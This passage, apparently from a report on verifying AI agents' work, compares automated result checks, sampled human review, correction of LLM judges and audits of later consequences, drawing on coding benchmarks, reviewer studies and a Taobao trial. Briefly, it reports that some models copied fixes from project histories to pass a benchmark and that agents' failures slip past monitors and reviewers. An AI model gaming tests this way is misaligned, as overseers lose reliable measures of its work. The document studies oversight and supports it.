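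| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When the agents saw only tool responses, most of the runs that reached the goal broke a rule, and a check on the goal alone would have missed this. Gupta and colleagues designed the tasks to involve hidden side effects, so ordinary work should go wrong less often, and each percentage is based on only 50 tasks. The comparison still supports checking all the changes a run causes. That can be a lot of data, since one logged operation produced 88 changes across four tables. Because of cost and security, many companies either do not keep such logs or restrict access to them.

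Some result checks can run before an action is final, which partly answers another objection from critics, that the checks come too late to prevent harm. The file-transfer program reports success only after the checksums match. A shop can similarly hold a refund as pending until a check passes, which adds a short delay. This is harder when the action can't be held back, or when the damage comes from workflows that start only once the change has gone through.

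### Code that passes its tests

Programming has some of the most developed result checks, and researchers have closely studied what those checks miss. In SWE-bench and its hand-screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, the agent's patch must pass every hidden test. The tests check that the patch fixes the reported bug and that existing features still work.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether patches that pass such tests are good enough to use. In its *Research Update* (2025), it gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 patches, 4 of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one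 had missing or incorrect core functionality. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68 percent of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the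 models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejections do not show that half of all passing patches were wrong. Other rejected patches failed to fix the reported bug or broke other code, and better tests should catch those failures.

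METR's own caveats answer much of this objection. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automatic style checks and tests they normally run. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller today. Supporters of output verification can add that every recurring complaint suggests another check. A project can add one for formatting or test coverage, and under the product rule, a patch that fails it no longer passes.

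### Tests that are wrong

The checks can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs although the description mentioned only one.

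The figure is high partly because the audit looked at tasks that a model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason for repeated failure. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16 percent of the 500 in the benchmark if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research group, put the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark at 5 to 10 percent. METR's maintainers looked at rejected patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one of the tasks.

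OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Engineers found 249 in a separate review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

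Most of these flaws make a check reject correct work, which wastes effort but does not let a bad result through. Weak tests are a more serious problem for catching failures that leave a clean trace, because an incomplete fix can pass them. The agent-assisted review identified weak tests as the main flaw in 4.1 percent of tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4 percent. These percentages do not measure how many incomplete fixes passed.

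Even a sound test doesn't show how an agent found its solution, because a copied fix passes for the same reason as an original one. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after it discovered that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

AI models also make faulty checks easier to find. In OpenAI's review, agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74 percent of the flagged cases, though the engineers found more problems overall. Before relying on its own tests, a company could have agents check them for gaps in the same way.

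### Work without a cheap check

Much useful work has no test. METR gives the example of documentation, whose quality is hard to assess with a program because it is ordinary prose. Similarly, software can confirm that a market report's sums add up and its quoted sources exist, but it can't easily detect whether the report omits an important competitor or draws the wrong conclusion.

Benchmarks make result checks seem to work for more kinds of tasks than they do, because benchmark designers choose tasks that these checks can grade. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks with a single correct end state, which excluded requests that a competent employee could resolve in several ways. On 477 of their 507 tasks, the checks also don't cover the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly to the customer still passes.

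Supporters can answer part of this objection by breaking a report into claims and checking those that have a definite answer. For the rest, they need a judge who can assess the work as a whole. METR treats it as an open question how well language models can do this for messier tasks. OpenAI uses trained human reviewers for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

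## The case for people checking a sample

People who favour spot checks argue that programs can't grade some work well, such as a market report. If nobody can write down in advance what a correct result looks like, a person has to look at the result. Supporters also argue that spot checks are useful for work with good automatic checks, because a company can read a random sample of runs to estimate how many failures all its other checks miss.

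Most teams that run agents already use human checks in some form. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation, 74 percent used human checks, 52 percent an LLM judge and 42 percent fixed rules. These percentages are rough because so few people answered and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The figure for human checks also includes cases where experts or users approve every output, which is much more than a spot check.

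Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, experts read the low-confidence cases, and the team also read a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

### How many runs to read

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all runs fail and staff read $n$ runs chosen at random. If they recognise every failure they read, the probability that they see at least one is

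$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1 percent of runs fail, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 299 runs, since $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$. The total number of runs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A company with a million runs a month needs to read about as many as one with 20,000.

Staff can use the same formula to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when they find nothing wrong. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent after 300 checked runs without a failure, or below about 10 percent after 30.

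Measuring the rate takes more reading than detecting a failure. For a margin of error $d$ at 95 percent confidence, the sample size is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a rate of 2 percent and a margin of one percentage point, the sample needs about 750 runs. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes four times as many.

The annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on LLM judges' criticisms of agent runs, took about 20 minutes per run on τ-bench and 30 minutes on data-analysis code. At 20 minutes each, reading 299 runs takes 100 hours and reading 750 takes 250 hours. A team with 1,000 runs a day that reads 2 percent of them would spend nearly seven hours a day reading and reach 299 runs after 15 days. It could then estimate its failure rate fairly well, but 98 percent of its wrong refunds would have gone through without anyone reading the run.

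### Runs that no monitor flagged

Companies can save time by having people read only the runs that software flags. These reviews show how many flags are false alarms, but not how many failures the software missed.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human reviewers who read them all confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as the agent losing track of the cart or mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order. If staff had read only the conversations the gate rejected, they would have found none of these defects. The gate checked only for crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded conditions. In a set of 220 conversations, an LLM judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. The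 result does not give a general miss rate, because it comes from one product with simulated customers and counts distinct defects rather than failed runs.

People can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by reading a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and people find that 100 of the 500 really failed. They then read 300 of the 9,500 unflagged runs and find six failures, or 2 percent. That suggests about 190 missed failures, so the monitor's recall, the share of failures it catches, is roughly 100 out of 290, or 34 percent. With only six failures in the sample, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 53 percent. Even if the sample contained no failures, the monitor could still have missed about 95 by the rule of three, and it might be catching only half of all failures.

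### Sampling by risk

A random sample consists mostly of successful runs, which is an inefficient way to find faults to fix. Staff can instead read more of the runs with a high risk score, provided they correct for this when they estimate the overall rate. The correction weights each failure by the inverse of its chance of selection:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

$N$ is the total number of runs and $S$ is the sample. $y_i$ is 1 if the reviewer finds that run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that run $i$ was picked.

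For example, a risk score might divide 10,000 runs into 1,000 high-risk and 9,000 low-risk runs. Staff read 200 from each group and find 40 failures among the high-risk runs and 2 among the low-risk runs. The raw failure rate, 42 out of 400, is 10.5 percent, which is far too high because high-risk runs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. Each high-risk run read represents 5 runs, and each low-risk run represents 45. The weighted estimate is $40 \times 5 + 2 \times 45 = 290$ failures, a rate of 2.9 percent. A simple random sample of 400 would have given the engineers only about 12 failures to study, instead of 42.

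But the estimate now depends heavily on a few low-risk failures. Finding one more would raise the estimated overall rate by almost half a percentage point. Clean failures such as the keyboard refund tend to be among these low-risk runs. If staff never read low-risk runs, $\pi_i$ is zero for all of them and no weighting can account for the failures they miss. The teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews avoid this problem by reading some high-confidence cases.

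How much of an agent's work a company needs to review also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### Correcting a cheap judge

An LLM judge can read every run, but it raises false alarms and misses failures, so the share of runs it flags is not the failure rate. People can label a small sample of runs and use those labels to correct the judge's figure.

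The older method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the share of failed runs that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of sound runs that it flags by mistake. The judge's overall flag rate is then $q = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the form used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

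*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a version for this kind of problem:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the failure rate that people found in their sample, and $q_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's flag rate on the same runs. If the judge flags a larger share of all runs than of the sample, the sample probably contained slightly too few failures, so the formula raises the estimate. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets.

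In an invented example, a judge flags 8 percent of 10,000 runs. People label a separate random sample of 500 runs from the same period, and the judge evaluates those runs too.

| People's finding | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 24 | 456 | 480 |

The judge catches 12 of 20 failures, so $t$ is 60 percent, and it wrongly flags 24 of 480 sound runs, so $f$ is 5 percent. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is $(0.08 - 0.05)/(0.60 - 0.05)$, or 5.5 percent. For the other method, $\bar{y}$ is 4 percent and $q_{\text{sample}}$ is 36 out of 500, or 7.2 percent. With $\lambda = 0.3$, which is close to the best value for these data, the estimate is $4 + 0.3 \times (8 - 7.2)$, or 4.2 percent.

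| Method | Estimated failure rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8.0% | not meaningful, because the judge is biased |
| Human labels alone | 4.0% | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.5% | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.2% | ±1.6 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. The false-alarm rate of 5 percent is uncertain by about two points, which is large compared with the gap between 8 and 5, and dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles the error. The method is more useful when the company wants to reuse old labels. The company can apply the same $t$ and $f$ to next month's runs without any new reading, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if the agent starts to fail in new ways.

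Prediction-powered inference makes the 500 labels about as informative as 600 would be without the judge. That saves about 33 hours of reading, and a more accurate judge would save more. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is biased. The method still needs a new random sample of labels for each population of runs.

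Rogan-Gladen works especially poorly when failure rates are low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. With that false-alarm rate, any flag rate below 3.2 percent produces a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. A company whose agents fail 1 percent of the time could easily get a negative estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels in one category for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. With a gate like the coffee agent's, which flags nothing, $t$ and $f$ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. In that case, prediction-powered inference returns the human estimate.

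### How well people review

All these calculations assume that the reviewer is right, and recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many failures.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality, participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

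In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but their checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved a billing function that ignored refunds, which a participant could expose by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of this kind but didn't see what it meant. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

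Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but the pattern resembles *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. This is a problem for spot checks because reviewers read long series of mostly correct runs.

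The participants were not professional reviewers, and their results varied by task and experience. They fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The overall rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Feedback may help, although practice could explain part of the gain.

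Showing reviewers more of the agent's process does not necessarily help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps in a clean failure also seem logical, so checking them this way does not reveal the error.

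In a later experiment with 12 other people, half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Participants took about four minutes per answer and judged 73 percent correctly with the ordinary display and 77 percent with an improved one. The improved display made them more confident, especially when they accepted a wrong answer.

Experts miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The problem is older than AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of its ten major errors.

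People can still notice problems that other checks miss. In the three experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human caught only 12, 12 and 26 percent of the sub-agents' errors, though these shares understate human ability if other agents corrected some errors first. The agents mostly looked for problems in code and logs, while the human asked whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the human noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data.

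When reviewers miss failures, their estimate of the failure rate is too low. If they recognise 40 percent of failures, a true rate of 1 percent looks like 0.4 percent. They then need to read 748 runs rather than 299 for a 95 percent chance of recognising at least one failure, and 300 runs without a reported failure only rule out rates above 2.5 percent. A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known failures among the runs they review, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and correct the estimate accordingly. The planted failures need to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the correction will be too small.

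### Whether reviewers agree

Reviewers usually agree when the task has a clear goal. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs of agents that operate phones, and pairs of students agreed on success or failure 88.4 percent of the time on average. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agreement was between 89 and 99 percent for three agents that operate desktop software.

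People agree much less on where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), two annotators who read the same long failed run picked the same step as the root cause only 40.3 percent of the time. A company can still estimate its failure rate despite this disagreement, but it may need several people to read each run if it wants to know what to fix.

Open-ended work is even harder for people to check. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by agents contained major methodological errors. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This weakens the argument that people can check work when nobody can define a correct result, since reviewers don't have a definition either. A company can have several people read each run and discuss their differences, but that multiplies the cost,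 and the judgment they agree on is partly a convention.

High agreement can also be misleading. Two people reviewed every failed coding run for *Failure as a Process* (2026), and their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on a similar scale. But both started from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have pulled them towards the same answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges the same risk, because its labelling form showed the judge's verdict. Labels meant to correct a judge should come from people who haven't seen its verdict.

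### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the error look credible. The military called off the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

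According to Schuler, officials discovered the error when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which also draws on CNN, instead credits a Special Operations Command analyst who found that AI had generated the report. Neither account describes a routine or random check. Anyone reading only the finished report would have seen a conventional document, so a useful review had to examine the evidence behind it.

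A small random sample would probably have missed this report. If a single error could start a war, people need to check every such report before anyone acts on it. In the weighting formula, this means setting $\pi_i$ to 1 for each of these reports.

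## The case for auditing later consequences

When the shop's agent refunds a lamp under the old policy, every check that relies on the same outdated page approves the refund. An accountant later discovers the mistake by noticing that the shop is still refunding goods it meant to replace.

Supporters of outcome audits argue that nobody can write down every requirement in advance, so they judge an agent by what happens once people rely on its work. Errors the specification didn't cover can surface when staff reverse a refund, a customer reopens a ticket or a developer reverts code. Users can also reveal such errors, and they sometimes notice failures of cloud and AI services before the providers do.

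Google found a problem of this kind in its own software. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared functions written mostly by AI with functions typed mostly by people. All of them had gone through the company's usual review. Over a year, compute use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level in the AI-written functions, compared with 1.25 times in the others. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times. Nobody would notice this in a single function, and tests for correct output would not detect it.

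### Building an audit

The shop first has to choose which outcome to track. Reversed refunds are easy to count, but the count misses cases where a customer received $85 instead of $40 and didn't report it. Counting second messages about the same order catches more errors, but it also includes many customers who only want to know when their money will arrive.

Each outcome then needs a link to the run that caused it. The simplest way is to store the run's identifier in the payment record when the agent creates the refund. Otherwise staff have to guess the run from order numbers and dates, which is difficult if an agent and two employees all worked on the order.

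The follow-up period has to be long enough for harm to appear, and the same for every run. If the shop simply counts complaints to date, a version released last week will look better than one released in spring, because its customers have had less time to complain. The shop can leave out runs that it has not yet followed for the full period, say 60 days. Or it can use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which includes each run for as long as the shop has followed it:

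$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of runs still under observation and free of problems just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that develop a problem on that day. $S(t)$ is the estimated share of runs still free of problems after day $t$.

Finally, a reversal rate of 1.5 percent means little unless the shop can compare it with the rate for refunds issued by its staff or by the previous version of the agent. Ideally, the shop randomly assigns similar tickets to the agent and the comparison group, because the agent will look better than it is if it gets the easier tickets.

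In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) ran this kind of audit on code from five coding agents. They followed pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can review before merging them into its main code, and checked for a later fix merged within 30 days. To find candidate fixes, they searched for later changes labelled as fixes that edited at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9 percent had such a candidate.

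Most of the candidate repairs did not fix anything the agent's change had introduced. Claude Opus 4.8 read almost all the pairs to judge which later changes were real repairs, and it found one for only 4.5 percent of the agent changes. Linking by file alone would have overstated that rate about fivefold. One of the researchers agreed with 54 of 60 repairs that the model had confirmed. The method misses repairs made in other files, after 30 days or as part of a change with another label.

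Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent changes with human changes from the same projects and months. Confirmed repairs followed 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68 percent) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34 percent). Within the same project, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

At the time of merging, the records of faulty agent changes looked much like those of other agent changes. The faulty changes had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer comments, but they had almost the same number of commits (saved steps of work) and amount of rework. A stronger signal appeared only within projects, where a change with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair.

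### How many cases an audit needs

Harm is rarer than error, because many errors hurt nobody. Suppose a new version of an agent makes an error in 15 percent of runs, up from 10 percent, and one error in ten harms a customer. The rate of harm then rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a company needs approximately this many cases of each version:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

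The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80 percent.

| What the company counts | Old version | New version | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, observed directly | 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| Harm, if every harmed customer reports it | 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| Harm, if one harmed customer in five reports it | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 39,000 |

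Even with perfect reporting, detecting the same deterioration through harm takes 11 times as many cases as detecting it through errors. But auditing harm does not always take more work, because complaints and reversals are often on file already. Checking 680 runs of each version for errors takes roughly 450 hours if people need 20 minutes per run, as the annotators for *Counsel* did on τ-bench. A shop with 1,000 runs a day, split evenly between the versions, would have the 15,400 cases it needs for the harm audit after 16 days, though it would still have to wait 60 days for the last outcomes.

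The formula assumes that cases are independent. Runs that rely on the same outdated policy page tend to fail together, so each extra run adds less information. If runs come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the company has to multiply the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.02, the required sample rises from 7,700 cases to about 15,000.

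### Process and outcome in hospitals

Hospitals have long faced the same choice between measuring what doctors do (*process*) and measuring what happens to patients (*outcome*). In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) took heart attack treatments that were known to prevent deaths and used trial results to estimate how many lives a typical district hospital would save by using them optimally. They then calculated how many years of data it would take to find differences in quality from death rates.

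*Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial in the same issue of the BMJ, describes a comparison of two fictional hospitals that differed widely in their use of aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs and two other treatments. Even under ideal conditions, death rates were insensitive to quite wide variations in care.

Real hospitals add further complications, such as differences in how ill their patients are. A systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, found 36 relevant studies. Some used the same approach but reached conflicting conclusions. One found that hospitals that followed recommended practice more closely had lower death rates, while another found no such link.

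This history supports checking errors directly, but it supports watching the trace less strongly. Counting aspirin prescriptions is a good measure of care because trials have already proved that aspirin saves lives. A company that counts loops and tool errors usually has no such proof that they lead to wrong refunds. An outcome audit can help supply that proof by showing whether the runs a monitor flags cause more harm than the others.

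### Delay, silence and unclear causes

How long an audit takes depends on the work. Among the merged changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, half of the repairs recorded within 30 days came in the first week. In one example from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a human maintainer took three weeks to remove an insecure way of running system commands from AI-written code. Audits of cancer care take much longer because hospitals typically measure its outcome by five-year survival, as *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* notes. A company may have replaced its agent several times before such results arrive.

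Many failures are never reported. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found that 22.7 percent of the agent-introduced problems detected by code-scanning software were still in the latest version of the projects. An audit that only counts repairs would miss these problems. Clean failures are especially likely to go unreported if the agent also claims success. A new version of the agent that words its messages more confidently could reduce complaints without reducing errors. The shop can correct for some of this by contacting a random sample of customers who didn't complain.

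An outcome can also have several causes. A refund may be reversed because the agent made a mistake, the warehouse made an error or the customer changed their mind. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients*, a review of hospital measures, suggests that process measures are better suited to judging individual doctors, because outcomes also reflect the team, the hospital system and the patient. Random assignment solves this problem when comparing two versions, because the other causes affect both groups about equally. It does not show what caused a particular reversal, so someone still has to investigate that run.

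An audit of later consequences detects harm only after it has happened. In the example with 7,700 cases per version, the new version harms about 116 customers before the comparison is complete, 39 more than the old version would have. A company can reduce the daily harm by giving the new version only a small share of the work, but then it takes longer to collect enough cases. If an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment, an audit can at most help prevent the next such loss.

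### Agent-written code after the merge

Open-source projects are well suited to outcome audits because their histories are public. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, with a rate ratio of 1.11 and a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45. But agent-written lines had corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49 percent higher rate. The overall ratio tended to be higher in projects that merged more changes without review. The estimated ratio for reverts was 1.42, but its interval of 0.57 to 3.54 is too wide to tell whether agent-written lines were reverted more or less often than human-written ones.

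At Google, AI-written C++ changes were less likely than human-written ones to be reverted after submission. The study by Tran and colleagues covers 3.52 million code changes, including code from simple autocompletion as well as from agents. AI-written changes broke the build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and reviewers opened 1.92 times as many discussions that had to be settled before submission. Strict review may have removed many of the faults, but the comparison does not adjust for differences between the two groups of changes.

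Two other studies traced bugs back to the changes that introduced or preceded them. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared equal numbers of merged agent and human changes in Python projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) started from bug fixes made by people and checked how often AI had written the previous change to the same file. It compared that rate with the AI share of all changes in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI changes preceded bug fixes as often as expected.

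| Study | Outcome | Agent or AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed repair within 30 days of merging | 3.68% of changes against 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Line changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% of lines against 2.7% |
| Tran and colleagues | Change reverted | about 0.9 times the human rate |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Change linked to a later bug, 2,275 changes in each group | similar or lower, with mostly non-significant differences |
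| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | AI change came just before a human bug fix | 0.33 (Claude Code), 0.38 (OpenHands) and 0.56 (Aider) times the expected share |

The ratios in the last row are low partly because agents often repair their own changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6 percent of the confirmed repairs to its own changes. A count that starts from human bug fixes omits these repairs.

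*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. The researchers followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged changes and analysed their survival in 88 ways. One of the agents was Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's lines were modified sooner than human lines. When they allowed for the similarity of lines within a project, only 3 did, about as many as chance would produce. One change contained 41.7 percent of Devin's lines, so the result also depended on whether the analysis gave equal weight to each line or to each change.

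They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. The rate of corrective changes to agent code was 0.68 times the rate for human code when keyword rules were used to classify the changes, and 1.37 times when language models were used. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Survival is a poor measure of failure because most modifications don't fix defects. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab estimate that only about a quarter did, for both agent and human code.

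The confirmed repairs are the most direct evidence in this group, because a judge compared each repair with the change it was meant to correct. They suggest that at least about 4 percent of merged agent changes contain a fault that someone finds and fixes within a month. Whether that is worse than human work is unsettled. The rate is far lower than METR's rejection rate, in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of test-passing patches, but merged changes have already been accepted, and many flaws never lead to a repair. The agents in the repair data also date from the first half of 2025.

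### Customer chats handled by an agent

Outcome data on other kinds of agent work are scarcer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best example, a randomised trial at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. In August 2024, the company gave 302 customer service workers an agent that handled standard requests under their supervision, while 345 others worked without it. The trial covered 680,676 chats, of which fewer than 10 percent were suitable for the agent.

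The agent did not significantly change how often customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Customers' ratings on a five-point scale fell by 0.41 points for the chats suitable for the agent. Only 17 percent of all chats in the trial received a rating, though customers of both groups of workers were about equally likely to leave one. The share was similarly low in an earlier Alibaba trial of an AI assistant for human staff, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which had about 0.39 million ratings for 2.56 million chats.

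Software monitored the agent's chats and called in a supervisor when it detected a frustrated customer or a request beyond the agent's abilities. Supervisors could also step in on their own. The agent finished 3,874 chats alone, 35 percent of those it started. Wang and colleagues matched each of these with a similar chat handled entirely by a person. The agent's chats were 65 percent shorter and were rated 0.86 points lower, but customers came back about equally often after both kinds of chat. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated rather than to unsolved problems.

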